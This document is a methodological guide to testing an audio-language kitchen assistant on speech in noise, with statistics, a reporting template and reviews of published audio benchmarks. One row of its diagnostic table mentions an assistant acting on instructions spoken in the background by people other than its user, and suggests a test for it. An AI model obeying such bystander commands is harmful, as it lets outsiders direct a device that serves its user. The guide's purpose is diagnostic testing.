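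The tester can calculate a confidence interval without knowing the correlation in advance. A computer draws 40 sentences at random from the 40 in a cell, allowing repeats and keeping each sentence's five words together, then recalculates the score. The middle 95% of the scores from several thousand such draws is the confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40–60% too small. By that estimate, a reported standard error of 3.5 points would be about 6 to 9 points.

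Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple average, but a threshold is more complicated because it comes from a fitted curve, which should be refitted after each draw. The thresholds are fairly precise because each uses all six SNRs. With a slope of 9 points per dB and a threshold near the middle of the range, the standard error is about 0.35 dB for a correlation of 0.3 and about 0.5 dB for a correlation of 1.

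To compare two versions of the assistant, the tester should give both the same files and analyse the difference between their scores on each sentence. Suppose each version has a standard error of 5.2 points in a cell. Treating the scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 7.4 points for the difference. If the sentence scores have a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the paired analysis reduces this to 5.2 points.

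If the versions were equally good, comparing them in all 30 cells at the 5% significance level would still find a difference in 1.5 cells on average. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can correct for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next smallest with 0.05/29, and so on until one exceeds its limit. It is simpler to choose the five thresholds as the main results before the test and treat the results for individual cells as exploratory.

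### Prompts, repeated runs and listeners

The tester runs every trial with three wordings of the prompt and reports each wording's score, since wording mattered so much in the Auditory Illusion Benchmark. Running each wording twice brings the total to 12,780 requests.

Repeated runs reduce the random variation in a model's answers but not the variation between sentences. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of sentences takes as many requests as a second run but halves the variance, so new sentences are usually a better use of requests. Each sentence's runs must be averaged before calculating the standard error, so that repeated answers aren't counted as new sentences.

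Miller also advises against making scores steadier by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lowering it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the differences between questions. The kitchen test should use the product's own temperature setting.

The tester can also check the analysis by treating the two runs as if they came from different assistants. The comparison should show a significant difference only about 5% of the time. For a second check, a colleague can secretly lower the SNR of a copy of the recordings by 3 dB. The measured threshold should then be 3 dB worse.

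Fifteen native speakers with normal hearing provide the human comparison. Each hears every sentence only once, with one of the five competing sounds, so nobody can learn a sentence from an easier version. Different groups hear different combinations, so each of the 1,200 recordings gets three listeners. People and the model both receive the list of possible words. The human thresholds will be less precise when the competing sound is another talker, because listeners differ greatly in how well they ignore one. If individual thresholds in that condition have a standard deviation of 4 dB, the average of 15 people has a standard error of about 1 dB.

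### Reading the results

The made-up thresholds for the assistant show why it needs to be tested with several competing sounds. Where people still understood more than half of the words at −16 dB, the table gives only an upper limit for their threshold.

| Competing sound | Assistant | People |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speech-shaped noise | −6.4 dB | −7.0 dB |
| Kitchen sounds | −8.1 dB | −11.3 dB |
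| Opposite-sex talker | −5.2 dB | Below −16 dB |
| Same-sex talker | +1.8 dB | −10.6 dB |
| Same-sex talker, reversed | −3.9 dB | Below −16 dB |

In steady noise, the difference between the assistant and people is too small to distinguish from chance. With a competing talker of the same sex, the assistant needs an SNR 12.4 dB higher than people do. Its threshold is −13.0 dB when it receives only the glimpses from those mixtures, so the recordings contain much more usable speech than it uses.

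The two-talker trials suggest a reason. The assistant gives the right talker's answer in 104 of 200 trials and the other talker's in 76. But it gets both questions right for only 12 of the 100 mixtures, fewer than the 25 expected if it chose a talker at random each time, so it often reports the same voice whichever sample it receives. A better microphone would do little to fix that, so the developers should first find out why the model makes so little use of the sample.

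Other patterns call for different follow-up tests.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low score on clean speech | Accent, vocabulary or prompt | Try other talkers and wordings |
| Low score on glimpses, similar score on the mixture | Too little audible speech, or damage from the processing | Fill the holes with steady noise |
| High score on glimpses, many answers from the other talker | Source confusion | Use a longer voice sample or a less similar talker |
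| High score on glimpses, low score on the mixture, few answers from the other talker | Faulty grouping, or disruption by any voice | Compare the reversed talker, then use tone and melody tasks |
| Same voice reported with either sample | The model ignores the cue | Describe the target in words, then change the talkers' levels |
| Words returned for noise alone | Guessing | Allow blanks and count inserted words at each SNR |
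| Good on files, poor on the device | Echo, speech detection or gain control | Change one of them at a time |
| Acts on background instructions | Failure to tell the user from other people | Repeat with the user's voice sample and without it |

### A reporting template

A one-page report should let another tester repeat the evaluation and see its limits. The entries below are for the kitchen assistant.

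| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version and test date; files sent directly to the model |
| Purpose | Diagnosis, with people as the standard of accuracy |
| Input | One channel, 16,000 samples per second |
| Target speech | 240 new five-word commands from four talkers |
| Target cue | Three-second voice sample from another session |
| Competing sounds | All five, with the source of each recording |
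| SNR | −16 to +4 dB in 4 dB steps, using the total masker level while the target speaks |
| Main result | Five thresholds with 95% intervals, slopes and ceilings |
| Selection | Target answers, distractor answers, other errors and abstentions; mixtures with both answers right |
| Controls | Scores for clean speech, glimpses, noise alone and absent talkers |
| Prompts and runs | Full text of three wordings; two runs at the product's temperature |
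| Scoring | Target words correct; inserted words counted separately |
| People | 15 native speakers with tested hearing; headphones; one hearing; word list supplied |
| Statistics | Resampling by sentence; main comparisons chosen beforehand |
| Not tested | Echo, location, raised voices, children, second-language speakers |

The last entry keeps readers from applying the result too widely. Resampling sentences does not show how scores would vary with new talkers, so the report should give each of the four talkers' results separately.

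### Noise levels in published benchmarks

A published benchmark could save a developer this work, but the first thing to check is whether it includes the noise levels that matter. *AHELM* (2025), from Stanford University and partners, is one of the broadest benchmarks. It compares 14 audio-language models on ten aspects, including reasoning, bias, safety and robustness to noise. It also includes three simpler systems that each transcribe the audio with a recogniser and pass the text to GPT-4o.

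Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model overall and the most robust to noise, with a word error rate of 3.9%. The three simpler systems ranked second, third and fifth for robustness, ahead of most of the audio-language models. This is evidence that a dedicated recogniser can be a good choice for transcribing one person's speech.

But the noise was mild. *AHELM* takes its noisy recordings from *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), which adds noise to clean speech, and uses only the three easiest of its four levels. That paper gives two different lists of levels, so at the hardest level used, the speech is either 10 or 20 dB louder than the noise. People have little difficulty at either level. The benchmark doesn't test how models perform when a frying pan is as loud as the user, and its noise test has no competing talker. Each model also got only one prompt and one attempt,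 at a temperature of 0.

Yin and Choi (2025), in *Can Large Audio Language Models Understand Audio Well?*, cover harder conditions with SSEU-Bench. They mixed clean sentences with everyday sounds at 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 dB, and also tested the speech and the background alone. The models had to transcribe the speech, name the scene and list the sounds. These are the word error rates of the three models that transcribed speech well in quiet:

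| Model | Clean | 10 dB | 0 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 1.7% | 2.4% | 4.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | 4.0% | 6.2% | 11.2% | 37.7% |
| Step-Audio 2 Mini | 1.9% | 10.4% | 16.5% | 45.8% |

Step-Audio 2 Mini beats Qwen2-Audio on clean speech but does worse at every noise level, so a clean test would mislead someone choosing between them for use in a kitchen. None of the three models reaches a word error rate of 50%, so even −10 dB is not hard enough to measure their thresholds in this kind of noise. Yin and Choi report the spread over three runs, which is mostly small, but it shows how much a model's answers vary between runs, not how much the score would change with other sentences.

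They also found that asking for all three tasks at once can make transcription worse. Kimi-Audio's average error rate in noise rose from 10.2% to 17.8%. This matters for an assistant that should take an order and listen for a smoke alarm at the same time. But the benchmark has no human scores or competing talkers. It also doesn't show how many words the models would invent when there is only background sound, because they did not transcribe the background alone.

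The SNR needs particular care in benchmarks that layer several sounds. In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) added one to four natural sounds to each recording, drawn from a pasture, extreme weather, a classroom or the outdoors. They tested 11 models on six tasks, with more than 100,000 recordings. With outdoor sounds, Qwen3-Omni's word error rate rose from 1.7% in quiet to 5.7% with one sound and 557% with four. *RSA-Bench* also reports that models in the hardest conditions sometimes ignored the prompt and produced conversation or gibberish.

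Adding sounds makes a scene noisier as well as more complex. If each sound is as strong as the speech, as the method describes, going from one sound to four lowers the SNR from 0 to −6 dB. But the method also fixes the scaling factor at 1, which would leave every sound at its recorded level, so the true SNR is unclear. Clipping can also add distortion. The benchmark therefore shows that these models fail on crowded recordings, but not whether complexity, loudness or distortion is responsible.

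The same uncertainty affects its comparison of scenes. With three sounds, Qwen3-Omni's error rate was 4.8% in the classroom and 260% outdoors. The developers suggest that laughter and similar voices are especially harmful, while gaps between classroom sounds leave some speech audible. Both explanations are plausible, but the outdoor scene also includes a stream, and the outdoor sounds may have been louder.

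*RSA-Bench* also shows mathematical reasoning collapsing in noise while recognition of a speaker's sex holds up. This is weak evidence that noise harms reasoning in particular, because one misheard number can make a sum wrong, whereas a speaker's sex is audible throughout the recording. If a sum has four essential words and the model has an independent 80% chance of hearing each correctly, it hears all four correctly only 41% of the time. Giving the model a correct transcript would show how much of the failure comes from mishearing rather than arithmetic.

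One of its results agrees with the enhancement study by de Oliveira and colleagues. With one classroom sound, noise removal raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 4.2% to between 5.6% and 12.9%. A company should test a noise remover with its own model before adding it.

### Controls and human scores

Background sound can change what speech means. "It's time to go" means one thing with a school bell behind it and another with an emergency siren. *From Sounds to Scenes* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce CASU, a benchmark that tests reasoning across speech, brief events and continuous background sound. GPT-4o wrote the scripts, and the developers combined synthetic speech with real sounds. Models answer four-option questions, for example about the speakers' relationship or how a different sound would change the situation. The best models scored about 69–75%.

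The benchmark's most useful feature is a control that replaces each layer with noise. For Qwen2.5-Omni, three of the conditions gave these scores:

| Layers kept | Contextual reasoning | Identifying entities | Inferring roles | Counterfactual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 62.1% | 61.1% | 51.4% | 65.4% |
| Speech and events | 60.6% | 60.5% | 51.5% | 64.3% |
| Speech only | 57.5% | 53.4% | 49.8% | 55.2% |

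Speech alone earns most of the score on CASU. The paper concludes that removing any single layer causes a collapse, but removing the continuous background lowers the score by at most 1.5 points. Events help more than the background, especially on counterfactual questions. A high score is therefore only partial evidence that a model uses the whole scene. The benchmark's developers checked the balance of the mixtures by ear, which suits questions about meaning but can't provide a threshold. CASU also has no human score to show how hard the questions are.

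The simpler systems in *AHELM* are a similar control, because their language model receives only a transcript. They ranked second to fourth in detecting emotion. They did best on clips from the television series *Friends*, where the words often reveal the emotion, but ranked in the lower half on sarcasm, which depends more on tone of voice. A developer can add such a system to almost any benchmark. If it scores as well as the audio-language model, the questions do not require much listening.

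Only one of the five benchmarks, *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has substantial human data. *RAIL* organised 5,306 recordings into 32 tasks based on a theory of human mental abilities, and tested 26 models. Twenty-four listeners answered 640 of these items, 20 for each task, with two to five answers per item. People would have ranked seventh overall, but they scored higher than every model in auditory processing, with 64.0% against 61.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

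That lead of three points is uncertain because the seven auditory tasks have about 20 human-tested items each, which gives a model's average a standard error of about 4 points. Jin and colleagues report a very small p-value for the human advantage, based on all 26 models scoring below people. But that test assumes that the human score is exact and that the models are independent, although several belong to the same families.

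The *RAIL* task closest to the kitchen problem uses speech distorted by babble, echo, music or filtering. People scored 70.3%, six models scored 75%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90%. The task has only 20 items, so a score of 75% has a standard error of nearly 10 points, and even Gemini's lead over people is about four items. The score also combines all four kinds of distortion, so it can't show which of them caused the errors. *RAIL* is more useful for finding broad weaknesses to investigate than for deciding whether a model hears speech in noise as well as people do.

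| Benchmark | Competing sounds | SNR | Human scores | Useful control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AHELM* | White and everyday noise | 10 dB or higher | None | Transcript-only systems |
| SSEU-Bench | Everyday sounds | −10 to +10 dB | None | Speech and background alone |
| *RSA-Bench* | One to four natural sounds | Changes with the number of sounds | None | Clean speech |
| CASU | Events and background | Balanced by ear | None | Layers replaced with noise |
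| *RAIL* | Babble, echo, music and filtering | Combined into one score | 640 items | Separate scores for 32 tasks |

None of the five benchmarks tests whether a model reports the right talker when two people speak at once, so a developer would need something like MUSA for that. Only *RAIL* has a task on where sounds come from, and in it the model reports their direction, which doesn't show whether location helps it follow speech. The assistant in the invented evaluation had the most trouble with a competing talker of the same sex, and it could still score well on all five benchmarks.

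### Controlled mixtures and real kitchens

Shah and colleagues argue for controlled noise because natural recordings combine too many difficulties. A recording in Common Voice may involve a cheap microphone, background noise and a non-native speaker. A high error rate on such recordings shows that users would have trouble, but not what the developer should fix.

Controlled mixtures have the opposite weakness, since their conditions may be rare in real use. Yin and Choi spaced their SNRs evenly because they found no public data on how often each level occurs in different scenes. An average over those levels describes a user who spends equal time at each. A company could measure the levels in volunteers' kitchens and weight its results by how often each occurs. The invented Models A and B both averaged 45% over four SNRs, but if users spend 70% of their time at 0 dB, 20% at −3 dB and 10% at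 −6 dB, Model A gets 70% of their words right and Model B gets 54%.

Playing controlled recordings in a real kitchen keeps much of the benefit of both approaches. One loudspeaker plays the target speech and another plays the competing sound, while the assistant picks up both through its own microphones. If each recording lasts six seconds, all 1,200 take two hours. The test includes the room's echo, the positions of the sounds and the device's own processing, and the tester still knows exactly what each talker said. Comparing the results with those for the original files shows how much the room and device worsen performance.

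Loudspeakers can't reproduce the Lombard effect, which is the way people change their speech in noise. People speak louder, often without intending to, and tend to raise their pitch and lengthen their vowels. If a fan makes a kitchen 10 dB noisier and the user speaks 4 dB louder, the SNR falls by only 6 dB. Calm studio speech and loud noise are therefore an unusual combination, even at a realistic SNR. At the same SNR, people generally understand raised voices more easily than calm ones, but a model trained mostly on calm speech may not benefit as much.

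The tester can include this effect and still control the noise. The four talkers record their commands again while hearing kitchen noise through headphones, which keep the noise out of the recording. Mixing the calm and raised voices with the same noise at the same SNR shows how the change in speaking style affects the model. A second comparison keeps the natural difference in loudness and shows how much users gain by speaking up.
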